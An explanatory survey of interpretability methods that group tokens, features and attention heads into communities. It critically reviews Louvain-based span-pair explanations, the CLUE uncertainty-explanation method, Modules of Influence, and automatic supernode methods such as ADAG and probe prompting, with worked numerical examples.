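Suppose 12 of the 16 links between the two example sentences have a weight of 0.10 and the other four have a weight of 0.12: "Two"–"walking", "women"–"are", "are"–"men" and "running"–"Two". The Louvain algorithm returns exactly these four meaningless pairs. Their modularity is only 0.036, so the analyst should suspect that the graph has little structure. But the final list of span pairs contains link weights and not modularity, so a reader would not see this low value.

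To check whether the communities could be due to chance, an analyst could shuffle the weights many times, run the algorithm on each shuffled graph, and compare the modularity with that of the real graph. If shuffled graphs often reach modularity as high, the communities are not worth reporting. Even if they rarely do, the test would only show that the scores have structure, not that the model used it.

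### Different runs, different phrases

The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the nodes. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the order had no significant influence on modularity in preliminary tests. Because very different groupings can have the same modularity, this finding is less reassuring for someone who wants to interpret the groups than for someone who only wants high modularity.

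Suppose six equal links connect the words of "Women run fast" and "Men walk slowly" in the ring "Women"–"Men"–"run"–"walk"–"fast"–"slowly"–"Women", and the algorithm breaks ties by choosing the word that comes first in the text. If it starts with "Women", it finds the groups "Women"–"Men", "run"–"walk" and "fast"–"slowly". If it starts with "slowly", it finds "slowly"–"Women", "Men"–"run" and "walk"–"fast". Both divisions have a modularity of 0.167, but only the first makes sense as an explanation.

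Exact ties are rare in real attention weights, but near-ties are more realistic, and a small change in the scores can then replace one set of groups with another. Ray Choudhury and colleagues' examples include one sentence pair twice, with "girl" and "daughter" as the top pair in one case and "while" and "watches" in the other. They do not explain the difference. The two results may come from different models, since they studied six classifiers, but unstable communities could also cause the difference.

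A simple check is to run the algorithm with many random node orders, count how often each pair of tokens shares a community, and keep only the groups that recur. This detects dependence on node order but not the other problems. The four meaningless pairs in the noisy example would recur in every run, because they come from the scores rather than the node order. To test whether small differences in the scores matter, the analyst has to vary the scores too, for example by calculating sampled Shapley values several times.

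### The wrong chance model

The standard chance model allows links between any two nodes. In a bipartite token graph, "Two" and "women" cannot have a link, but the model still predicts one and lowers the modularity of any community that contains both. Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, proposed a version that expects links only between the two sides:

$$Q_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g_i = h_j}\Bigl(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i d_j}{m}\Bigr).$$

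Here $i$ runs over the premise tokens and $j$ over the hypothesis tokens, $k_i$ and $d_j$ are their total weights, and $g_i$ and $h_j$ are their communities.

For the worked example, Barber's formula gives the same four values as the standard one. To see why, let $K$ be the total weight of a community's premise tokens and $D$ the total for its hypothesis tokens. The standard model subtracts $(K+D)^2/4m^2$ for the community, and Barber's subtracts $KD/m^2$. The difference is

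$$\frac{(K+D)^2}{4m^2} - \frac{KD}{m^2} = \frac{(K-D)^2}{4m^2}.$$

This is zero when the two sides have equal weight, as in every community of the example. Otherwise, the standard formula penalises the community for the imbalance.

The penalty can cut a word off a phrase. Suppose the premise contains "very young girl" and the hypothesis contains "child", in a graph with a total weight of 2.4. "Young" and "girl" have a combined weight of 1.2 and are already in a community with "child", which has a weight of 0.8. "Very" has a total weight of 0.3, of which 0.11 goes to "child". Under the standard model, the expected weight between "very" and the community is 0.125, which is more than 0.11, so "very" stays out and the span is "young girl". Under Barber's model, the expected weight is only 0.10, so "very" joins and the phrase is complete. Barber's correction will not always complete a phrase,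 but it does compare the graph with one that could exist.

Barber also introduced an algorithm called BRIM that uses the two-sided structure. It fixes the communities of the hypothesis tokens and puts each premise token in the community that raises $Q_B$ most. It then fixes the premise tokens, reassigns the hypothesis tokens in the same way, and keeps alternating. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, explains that this works well because the best groups on one side are easy to find once the groups on the other are known. *Maximizing Barber's bipartite modularity is also hard* (2013) proves that finding the best division of both sides together is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently for all large graphs. For two sentences of four words each, a computer can check every division.

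### Have these remedies been tried on token graphs?

The Leiden algorithm (2019) is the best-known replacement for Louvain. Louvain can leave a community badly connected, or even in separate pieces, when a node that held it together moves to another community. After moving nodes and before merging them, Leiden also checks each community and splits it into well-connected parts where necessary.

This probably matters less for attention graphs than for most others. Attention weights are almost never exactly zero, so each premise token has at least a weak link to each hypothesis token, and a community with tokens from both sides cannot fall into separate pieces. It would matter more if the analyst first removed weak links. Leiden also keeps the modularity formula, so the resolution limit and the unsuitable chance model remain unless the analyst replaces the formula as well.

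Ray Choudhury and colleagues report no tests of Leiden, Barber's modularity or repeated runs. Sun and colleagues' 2024 comparison of explanation types and *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) also name only the Louvain algorithm for grouping tokens. This preference extends beyond research on language models. In a 2023 retrospective, *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, the developers of Louvain remark that many people equate community detection with maximising modularity, despite its limitations and the alternatives.

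The evidence therefore does not show how often these weaknesses affect real explanations. A first test would be to change only the node order and measure how often the top-ranked span pair changes. This requires no new annotations or language model runs, since the attention weights stay the same.

### Modules of Influence

In the October 2025 preprint *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, Moradi examines stability much more closely, but with a different kind of graph. Moradi introduces Modules of Influence, a method that looks for groups of features that tend to matter together across many predictions. It is designed for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as a person's income, education and working hours.

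The method starts with an attribution score for every feature in every prediction. Two features have a strong link if their scores tend to be large in the same predictions. By default, the weight is the cosine similarity of the absolute scores:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\sum_s |\phi_{si}|\,|\phi_{sj}|}{\sqrt{\sum_s \phi_{si}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s \phi_{sj}^2}},$$

where $\phi_{si}$ is the score of feature $i$ in prediction $s$. If income scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 in three predictions, and working hours score 0.2, 0.05 and 0.15, the weight is 1, the maximum. Moradi then keeps a link only if each feature is among the other's strongest neighbours, usually the top 10 to 30, and runs the Leiden algorithm to find communities, which he calls modules.

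To measure stability, Moradi draws 200 new samples from the data with replacement, finds the modules in each, and matches them with the originals. The stability index is the average overlap between matched modules, where overlap is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. He uses this index to choose settings such as the number of neighbours. He reports that unstable modules also gave inconsistent results when he removed them from the input.

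On synthetic data with known groups, the modules matched the true groups with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 ± 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level. Grouping features by their SHAP interaction scores gave 0.69 ± 0.08, and by correlations in the raw data, 0.52. The advantage over SHAP interactions is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

A module may have little influence, even if it is large. In one set of results, removing the largest module, which had 43 features, made no measurable difference to the model's fit ($R^2$), while removing a module of five features changed $R^2$ by 0.026. A strong link also does not mean that two features interact. Two features that each score 0.3 in every prediction have a cosine similarity of 1, even if the model simply adds their effects. Moradi therefore tests interactions separately by comparing the effect of removing two modules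 together with the sum of their separate effects. He describes the modules as hypotheses and warns that they depend on the attribution method and on how the analyst builds the graph.

Each of these modules describes a tendency across a dataset, whereas a span pair is a claim about one output. A module's features may therefore not have mattered together in any particular prediction. A column such as income means the same thing in every row, so its scores can be compared across thousands of predictions, but the third word of a text has no fixed meaning from one text to the next. Table columns also have no natural order, so there are no neighbouring features to join into a phrase.

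The stability test does not transfer directly either, because a single text provides only one table of scores, not a sample of predictions. But an analyst can vary other things, such as the node order, the random sample behind the Shapley values, or the wording of parts of the text that should not matter, and apply the same overlap measure to the resulting spans. If "Two women" and "Two men" appear together in 95 of 100 runs, the grouping is at least reproducible, but if they appear together in only 40, even a natural-looking phrase is partly a product of the algorithm's arbitrary choices.

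## Can pairs of phrases explain why a model is uncertain?

A fact-checking model may be uncertain because the evidence conflicts. Span pairs can point to where it conflicts, which a confidence score such as 73% doesn't do. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun and colleagues, ACL 2026), also a chapter of Sun's thesis, introduced a method called CLUE. It extracts span pairs from a model's attention weights, uses a second model to label how the spans relate, and then has the first model write an explanation that refers to them. CLUE applies Ray Choudhury and colleagues' grouping method to generative models and to claims with several pieces of evidence.

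### Measuring the uncertainty

The input $X$ is a claim with two pieces of evidence, and the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE converts the logits of these three labels into probabilities and calculates their entropy:

$$u(X) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid X)\,\log P(y \mid X).$$

The entropy is 0 when the model gives one label a probability of 1, and reaches its maximum of about 1.10 when all three labels are equally likely.

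The following example, about whether cats spread a virus, is adapted from one in the paper. The second piece of evidence uses the paper's wording, but the rest of the text and all the numbers are invented.

- **Claim:** "Cats can spread the virus."
- **Evidence 1:** "Infected cats passed the virus to other cats."
- **Evidence 2:** "No further transmission events to other animals or persons had occurred."

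If the model gives "supports" a probability of 0.50, "refutes" 0.40 and "neutral" 0.10, the entropy is 0.94, which is high. Swapping the probabilities of "refutes" and "neutral" would leave the entropy unchanged, but the new pattern would suggest that the evidence is insufficient rather than contradictory. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence and gaps in the model's knowledge can also cause uncertainty, and that CLUE covers only conflicts in the evidence.

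### From attention to labelled span pairs

CLUE compares the claim with each piece of evidence, and the two pieces of evidence with each other. For each of these three pairings, it does the following:

1. It extracts spans with the Louvain algorithm from the most important final-layer attention head, as Ray Choudhury and colleagues did, but averages the two attention weights between each pair of tokens into one link weight, $a'_{pq}$.
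2. It scores each pair of spans $w$ and $v$:

$$a_{wv} = \frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{p \in w}\sum_{q \in v} a'_{pq}.$$

3. It gives the span pairs to GPT-4o, together with the claim and both pieces of evidence, and GPT-4o labels each pair as agreement, disagreement or unrelated.

In the example, this could produce the following pairs:

| Pairing | Span pair | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence 1 | "spread the virus" + "passed the virus" | 0.10 | Agreement |
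| Claim and evidence 2 | "spread the virus" + "No further transmission events" | 0.08 | Disagreement |
| Evidence 1 and evidence 2 | "passed the virus" + "No further transmission events" | 0.06 | Disagreement |

The last row is the main addition to the earlier method, which had no links within the evidence.

Sun and colleagues describe the score as an average, but the printed formula divides only by the length of the first span. If all the links in the second row have a weight of 0.02, the pair scores 0.08, whereas pairing "spread the virus" with "transmission" alone would score 0.02. The formula therefore tends to give higher scores to pairs with longer spans in the second text.

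### From span pairs to sentences

CLUE then puts the three highest-scoring pairs and their labels into a prompt with three worked examples. The model must state its verdict and explain how each pair affects its confidence. In the cat example, it might write that the evidence supports the claim because cats passed the virus to other cats, but that its confidence is limited because the second piece of evidence reports no further transmission.

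A second version, CLUE with steering, uses the same prompt but also changes the model's attention as the model writes. In 100 selected attention heads, this version multiplies the weight on every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01, then rescales the weights. A head that gave the spans 20% of its attention would then give them about 96%. To select the heads, Sun and colleagues switched off each one in turn on 300 examples and kept those whose removal changed the entropy most.

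Steering makes the model more likely to discuss the chosen spans, but a modified model then writes the explanation. CLUE measures the uncertainty before this modification, so the explanation could describe an influence that steering created.

### Does the text mention what changes the uncertainty?

Sun and colleagues tested the explanations by inserting random words into the input. For example, they might change "passed the virus" to "quickly passed the virus". If "quickly" changes the entropy considerably, a faithful explanation should mention it. Their measure, Entropy-CCT, is the correlation between the size of the entropy change and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word:

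$$r = \frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\Delta u}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{\text{SD}(\Delta u)}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{(n_1+n_0)^2}}.$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the absolute change in entropy, and a bar denotes an average. $n_1$ is the number of insertions that the explanations mentioned, and $n_0$ is the number that they did not. A higher correlation is better, and a value near 0 means the explanations mentioned influential and uninfluential words about equally often.

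The experiments used 600 claims from each of two datasets, with 12 insertions per claim. HealthVer pairs health claims with scientific evidence, while DRUID contains real-world claims with evidence retrieved from various online sources. The baseline was a similar prompt that asked the model to find the three most influential span pairs itself.

| Dataset and model | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
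|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo-2-13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma-2-9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo-2-13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma-2-9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE scored higher than the baseline in every row, and steering always raised its score further. But much of its lead comes from the baseline's negative scores. On HealthVer, CLUE's score without steering was indistinguishable from 0 for all three models. Even the best correlation in the table, 0.102, means mentions account for only about 1% of the variation in entropy changes.

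Sun and colleagues interpret the average improvement from −0.094 to 0.062 as a rise of about 16 percentage points in the chance that the explanation mentions a truly influential word. They note that this conversion requires roughly balanced groups. Balance seems unlikely here because most explanations would probably not mention a random adjective. If both methods mentioned 5% of the inserted words, and half of the insertions had a large effect, the chance would rise by only about 3 points. Sun and colleagues also calculate their p-values as if all 7,200 insertions in a dataset were independent, although each claim supplied 12 of them, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

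The baseline also makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement. CLUE's prompt contains both extracted spans and labels from GPT-4o, while the baseline's prompt contains neither. Giving the model random span pairs with GPT-4o's labels would show whether it matters which spans CLUE extracts.

The gains over the baseline were similar in two more tests on HealthVer. With three pieces of evidence, steering raised Qwen's score from 0.08 to 0.13. With two pieces, it raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason before answering, from 0.12 to 0.18.

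### Where faithfulness can be lost

A CLUE explanation can be unfaithful because the attribution selected the wrong spans, GPT-4o's label doesn't match how the model related them, or the written text departs from both the spans and the label. Entropy-CCT tests the whole process at once, so a low score doesn't show which step failed.

None of the reported tests checks the attribution step separately. This step also has the same weakness as top-layer attention in BERT. These generative models calculate the label from the final vector of the last token in the prompt, so the final-layer links in CLUE's graphs don't affect the probabilities or the entropy.

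CLUE also doesn't use the entropy when it extracts span pairs. It selects the head that matters most to the answer, and would extract pairs the same way if the model were completely certain. The claim that these pairs explain the uncertainty comes only from the prompt. To test it, an analyst could delete "No further transmission events" or replace it with neutral text and measure the entropy again. If the probability of "supports" rose to 0.90 and the other two labels had 0.05 each, the entropy would fall from 0.94 to 0.39, which would be good evidence that the conflict caused the uncertainty.

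Sun and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels for 150 span pairs from HealthVer by hand and judged 129 (86%) correct. In 12 of the 21 errors, GPT-4o had labelled an agreement as unrelated, typically because one span was incomplete, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". In 35 of the 150 pairs, at least one span was incomplete or too vague, such as "is not". The written explanations repeated 13 of the 21 mislabelled pairs.

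This check measures whether the labels are correct, not whether they are faithful. If Qwen treated "No further transmission events" as a report of transmission, GPT-4o's correct label of "disagreement" would misrepresent how Qwen used the phrase. The explanation would attribute Qwen's uncertainty to a conflict that Qwen did not detect.

Having Qwen label its own span pairs might reduce this problem, although the labels it gives in a separate prompt may not match how it related the spans when it made its prediction. When Sun and colleagues tried this, Entropy-CCT fell from 0.033 to 0.025 on HealthVer and from 0.102 to 0.076 on DRUID. The HealthVer difference is too small to show that GPT-4o's labels were more faithful, and the DRUID difference is larger but still uncertain.

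Sun and colleagues measured how closely the written explanations followed the span pairs in the prompt. Coverage is the share of those pairs that the explanation mentions, where higher is better. The extraneous share is the proportion of mentioned pairs that were not in the prompt, where lower is better. The table gives results with steering.

| Model | Coverage, HealthVer | Coverage, DRUID | Extraneous, HealthVer | Extraneous, DRUID |
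|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Even with steering, the explanations mentioned fewer than one of the three span pairs on average, so the text only loosely reflects the attribution. All three models also mentioned fewer pairs on DRUID than on HealthVer but had higher Entropy-CCT scores on DRUID, so mentioning more pairs did not always go with a higher faithfulness score.

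Another test used a separate classifier to judge whether the explanation entailed the predicted label. CLUE with steering averaged 0.77 across the six settings, compared with 0.61 for the baseline. Its explanations were therefore more consistent with the label, but a good explanation of uncertainty may also give reasons to doubt the label, which could lower this score.

Entropy-CCT is also limited as a test of the text, because it checks whether the text mentions a word, not what the text claims about it. Since the measure uses absolute changes, an explanation that said a word increased the uncertainty would get credit even if the word had reduced it. Sun's thesis also discusses the objection that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the same internal computation produced both the answer and the explanation.

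### Did people prefer the explanations?

Sun and colleagues recruited 12 people through the online platform Prolific to rank Qwen's explanations for 40 claims. Each person ranked the baseline and both versions of CLUE for ten claims on five criteria. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better, and the share of first places that went to CLUE.

| Criterion | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering | First places for CLUE |
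|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 73% |
| Consistency | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 | 72% |
| Non-redundancy | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 | 76% |
| Coverage of important points | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 72% |
| Overall quality | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 68% |

The last column appears to combine both versions of CLUE. If so, people ranking at random would put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The 68% for overall quality is therefore no evidence of a preference, and the other figures are only slightly above chance.

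The average ranks also favour CLUE, but by less than a quarter of a rank. Participants agreed little with each other. Of the 20 values of Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, 16 were below 0.1. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to differences between participants. With so few participants, the study is weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations.

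They also suggest that steering involves a trade-off, because it improved Entropy-CCT but the unsteered version ranked slightly higher for overall quality. The difference in average rank was 0.02, which is too small to support this. But their proposed cause, that fragmentary spans make the text less natural, fits the errors they found by hand.

A separate user study in Sun's thesis tested how people use explanations of uncertainty when deciding whether to accept a model's verdict. Participants received an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty, or no explanation, and could open two pieces of evidence for each claim. They did not find either kind of explanation significantly more useful than the other. They relied mainly on the evidence, and 64% opened both pieces for every claim.

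## Can a model's internal features be grouped in the same way?

Researchers can group a model's internal features. Unlike a phrase-level explanation, which identifies text that influenced an output, a group of features identifies part of the computation between the text and the output.

Walker and Ewetz's attribution graphs link pieces of text. In circuit tracing, which follows computations through a model, the nodes of an attribution graph are input tokens, internal features and possible output tokens. "Feature graph" is a clearer name for the second kind.

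### From a model to a feature graph

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that ideally corresponds to one idea, such as Texas. The model's neurons could serve as features, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a transcoder, a second network that approximates the output of one of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token's representation separately). It builds this approximation from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

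The analyst replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders and runs the resulting replacement model on one prompt. Freezing the attention weights at their original values makes it possible to calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones. The analyst then builds the graph by tracing these contributions back from an output token to the input tokens.

A common test case is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for the model Gemma-2-2B still had 1,182 features after the weakest were dropped. Researchers make such graphs readable by merging features with similar roles into supernodes. One supernode might be "Texas", and another might be "say Austin", which groups features that promote "Austin" as the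 next token.

Until recently, people grouped features by hand. They looked at the texts that activated each feature most and the tokens it promoted, then judged its role in the prompt. That judgement is hard to reduce to a formula, because a feature with several meanings may belong in the "Texas" group because of only one of them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating a graph can take one to two hours.

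### ADAG, step by step

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, introduced a fully automatic method in April 2026. They applied it to neurons, although the later steps would also work with transcoder features:

1. **Trace the graph.** ADAG runs the original model normally but simplifies the calculation of gradients, treating nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers. It scores each neuron by its activity times its gradient, and keeps those that account for at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits.
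2. **Build two profiles of each neuron.** The input profile records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity. The output profile records how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the five leading logits.
3. **Compare the neurons.** Two neurons are similar only if both their profiles are similar.
4. **Cluster them.** Each cluster becomes a supernode.
5. **Describe the clusters.** One language model writes candidate descriptions of a cluster's average profiles. Another tries to predict the profiles from each description, and ADAG keeps the description with the most accurate predictions. A third model condenses the results into a short label.

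The profiles replace evidence that was too local, usually the token on which a feature was active and the feature's immediate effect on the next token. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

For the third step, let $a$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles and $b$ that of their output profiles. ADAG replaces negative values with zero, written $a^+$ and $b^+$, and takes the harmonic mean:

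$$s = \frac{2\,a^{+}b^{+}}{a^{+}+b^{+}}.$$

It then averages $s$ over all prompts in which both neurons appear. The invented values below show how this average differs from an ordinary mean.

| Two neurons with similar inputs and | $a$ | $b$ | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar outputs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| almost unrelated outputs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| opposite outputs | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

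The last row matters most. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and another suppresses it equally, switching off both may change nothing.

The fourth step uses spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as link weights and places each neuron in a space where strongly linked neurons are close together. It then groups neurons that are near each other. Unlike the Louvain algorithm, it requires the number of clusters in advance. Arora and colleagues chose 64 for questions about state capitals, 20 for a set of medical prompts and 256 for addition.

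### ADAG's results

With 64 clusters, 0.0% of neuron pairs within ADAG's clusters had completely opposite output profiles, compared with 10.3% for a standard clustering method applied directly to the joined profiles. However, ADAG's silhouette score was only 0.19. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. The neurons therefore have no sharp natural divisions, and the cluster boundaries depend partly on the chosen number of clusters.

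Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight supernodes made by hand. They measured the correlation between the real profiles and those predicted from each description. For input profiles, the language model's descriptions averaged 0.77 and a human expert's averaged 0.78. For output profiles, the language model's averaged 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The language model had an advantage because its description was the best of 20 by the same correlation measure.

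They tested the clusters by setting all the neurons in one cluster to zero. In the Dallas example, Llama 3.1 8B originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster labelled "capital city first token", it gave "Texas" 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect. These results fit the two steps that people had found by hand, in which the model recalls the state and then its capital.

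The medical test used a prompt that made Llama give harmful medication advice in 28% of replies. The table shows how often Llama did so after Arora and colleagues changed one cluster.

| Automatic label | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
| "urgent medication reminders" | 0% | 52% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
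| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters contain only 13 and 23 neurons, so their effects are striking. But the effects of removing the last two clusters are the opposite of what their labels imply. Removing a "safety deflection" should make harmful advice more common, and removing an "unsafe framing" should make it rarer. The interventions show that these neurons affect the model's output, but they don't confirm that the labels are correct.

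In the addition test, Arora and colleagues set each cluster to zero in turn, and the model still answered 18 + 24 with 42. The probability of 42 never fell below 70%, and it was 93.8% without the cluster labelled "sums near 42". The model probably adds with many overlapping rules of thumb, so the others compensate when one is missing. As with "men" and "walking", the test would have to remove several clusters together to show their effect.

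### Probe prompting

Probe prompting, which Birardi and Paulo first posted in November 2025, groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For the Dallas example, a language model writes probes such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and the method records where each feature is most active. The figures here come from the June 2026 revision.

Across the probes, one feature was active on "is", "the" and "as", often just before "capital", so the method named it "Say (capital)". In the original prompt alone, it was most active on "is", which might suggest that it detects that word. Fixed rules assign features to one of four roles: detecting one word, detecting a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and features that fit no rule are left out.

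This put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes. Birardi and Paulo tested such groups by swapping entities. To turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppressed the Indiana features, amplified the Minnesota ones, and checked whether the output contained the start of the name of Minnesota's capital. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Type of question | All groups for the entity | Best combination of groups | Random features | Most influential features |
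|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 43.1 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 15.6 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founders of companies | 25.8 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Painters' first names | 11.1 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The second column contains the headline results, but these use the best of seven combinations for each pair of entities. The first column is a fairer comparison with the most influential features, because both used one fixed set and searched only for a strength that worked. The groups still do better in every row of that column, though only narrowly for painters.

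Only the Dallas graph had a public human grouping. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin", their automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. They amplified an average of 97 features per attempt with the automatic groups, compared with four with the human groups.

Some failures show that a label can be too broad. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" features apparently represented Kansas cities in general. Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that they tested only one model, in English, on two-step factual questions, and did not compare their groups with those of another automatic method.

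### Grouping by a language model

The simplest approach, a pipeline from Patel and colleagues (August 2026), gives the whole task to a language model, GPT-5 mini. The model first describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. Processing a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one of about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

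Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a description of a supernode and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
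| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the pipeline, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups from the same kind of description that the test uses. The test also drew its wrong options from ungrouped features. After the pipeline has sorted a whole graph, these are mostly features it had labelled irrelevant, which are easy to reject. People grouped only about 34 features per graph and may have left out many relevant ones, which would make their wrong options harder to reject. The second test depends less on the descriptions and shows almost no difference between the pipeline's groups and people's. Both tests measure whether a group has a recognisable theme, not whether its features work together.

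In 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Setting these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it.

The main gap is that GPT-5 mini receives only each feature's description, not its layer, token position or links to other features. One feature described as "Texas" might be active on "Dallas" and another on the last word, where the model produces its answer. If the first feeds the second, merging them hides a step in the computation. Patel and colleagues also found the labels too coarse for arithmetic.

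ADAG and probe prompting use more evidence from the model itself:

| | ADAG | Probe prompting | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main features tested | Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma-2-2B | Single-layer transcoders, Gemma-2-2B |
| Basis for grouping | Effects of tokens on neurons, and of neurons on outputs | Activity on related prompts | Written descriptions |
| Can leave features ungrouped | No | Yes | Yes |

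The published results do not show which method is best, because the models, features and tests all differ.

### Communities of attention heads

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, August 2026) applies Louvain, which none of these three methods uses, to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. It builds its graph from the model's weights, without running any text through the model. Each head writes its results into a shared list of numbers, which later heads read. The graph links two heads if there is an unusually close match between the directions in which one writes and those the other reads.

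The Louvain algorithm divided the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of 0.283. Wang reran it with nine other random seeds, which change the order in which it processes the heads. Eight runs also found five communities, and one found six. The adjusted Rand index between the first division and the others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67.

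This index considers every pair of heads and measures how often two divisions agree on whether the pair belongs together. It then corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{\text{maximum agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Moving ten of the 133 heads from the largest community to the smallest would give a value of about 0.83, so a value of 0.84 does not mean that 84% of heads stayed in the same community. Moving another ten from the second-largest to the fourth-largest would lower the value to about 0.69. The communities are therefore mostly reproducible, but a substantial minority of heads can move between them from one run to the next.

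The test varies only the random seed. It does not show how a stricter rule for drawing links would affect the result, or whether shuffled links would produce similar modularity.

Wang also intervened on one community of 30 heads, which included all five of the model's known induction heads. Induction heads help the model copy a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's improvement on repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads from the same layers. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and freezing only the other 25 removed 72.9%. The community therefore included backup heads that a search for individual induction heads would miss.

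The other four communities remain untested, and the result is less clear in some larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the corresponding community had 443 of 1,024 heads, which left too few in the same layers to form a separate control group. Wang also stresses that the graph shows which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given text. Its nodes are heads rather than learned features, so it is not a feature graph like those used in circuit tracing.

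### Supernodes are not phrases

A supernode groups computations, so it does not have to match any phrase in the prompt. "Texas" can be a supernode for the Dallas prompt, even though the prompt does not contain that word and no phrase-level explanation of it could include it. One supernode can also respond to several phrases. In ADAG's results, a cluster labelled "Georgia Louisiana" promoted answers to questions about both Savannah and New Orleans.

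Other supernodes have no obvious source in the text. In one of Patel and colleagues' graphs, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma's next word was "Fork". Many river-related features were active, although the prompt did not mention water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it had planned ahead. A simpler possibility is that the words "North Fork" alone activated those features, because it is a common river name.

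Averaging ADAG's input profiles over a supernode gives every token a score, and an analyst could group the tokens into phrases as in any other attribution table. The resulting phrases would explain the supernode's activity, but to explain the output, the analyst would also need to show that the output depended on the supernode.

### What interventions can show

Changing a supernode's activity tests a feature graph much as deleting a phrase tests a phrase-level explanation, and it needs similar controls. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four domains, changing random features suppressed the original answer more than changing the labelled groups did. Suppressing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a group has the right label. A better test is whether the change produces a specific new answer, such as Minnesota's capital, because changing random features rarely did so.

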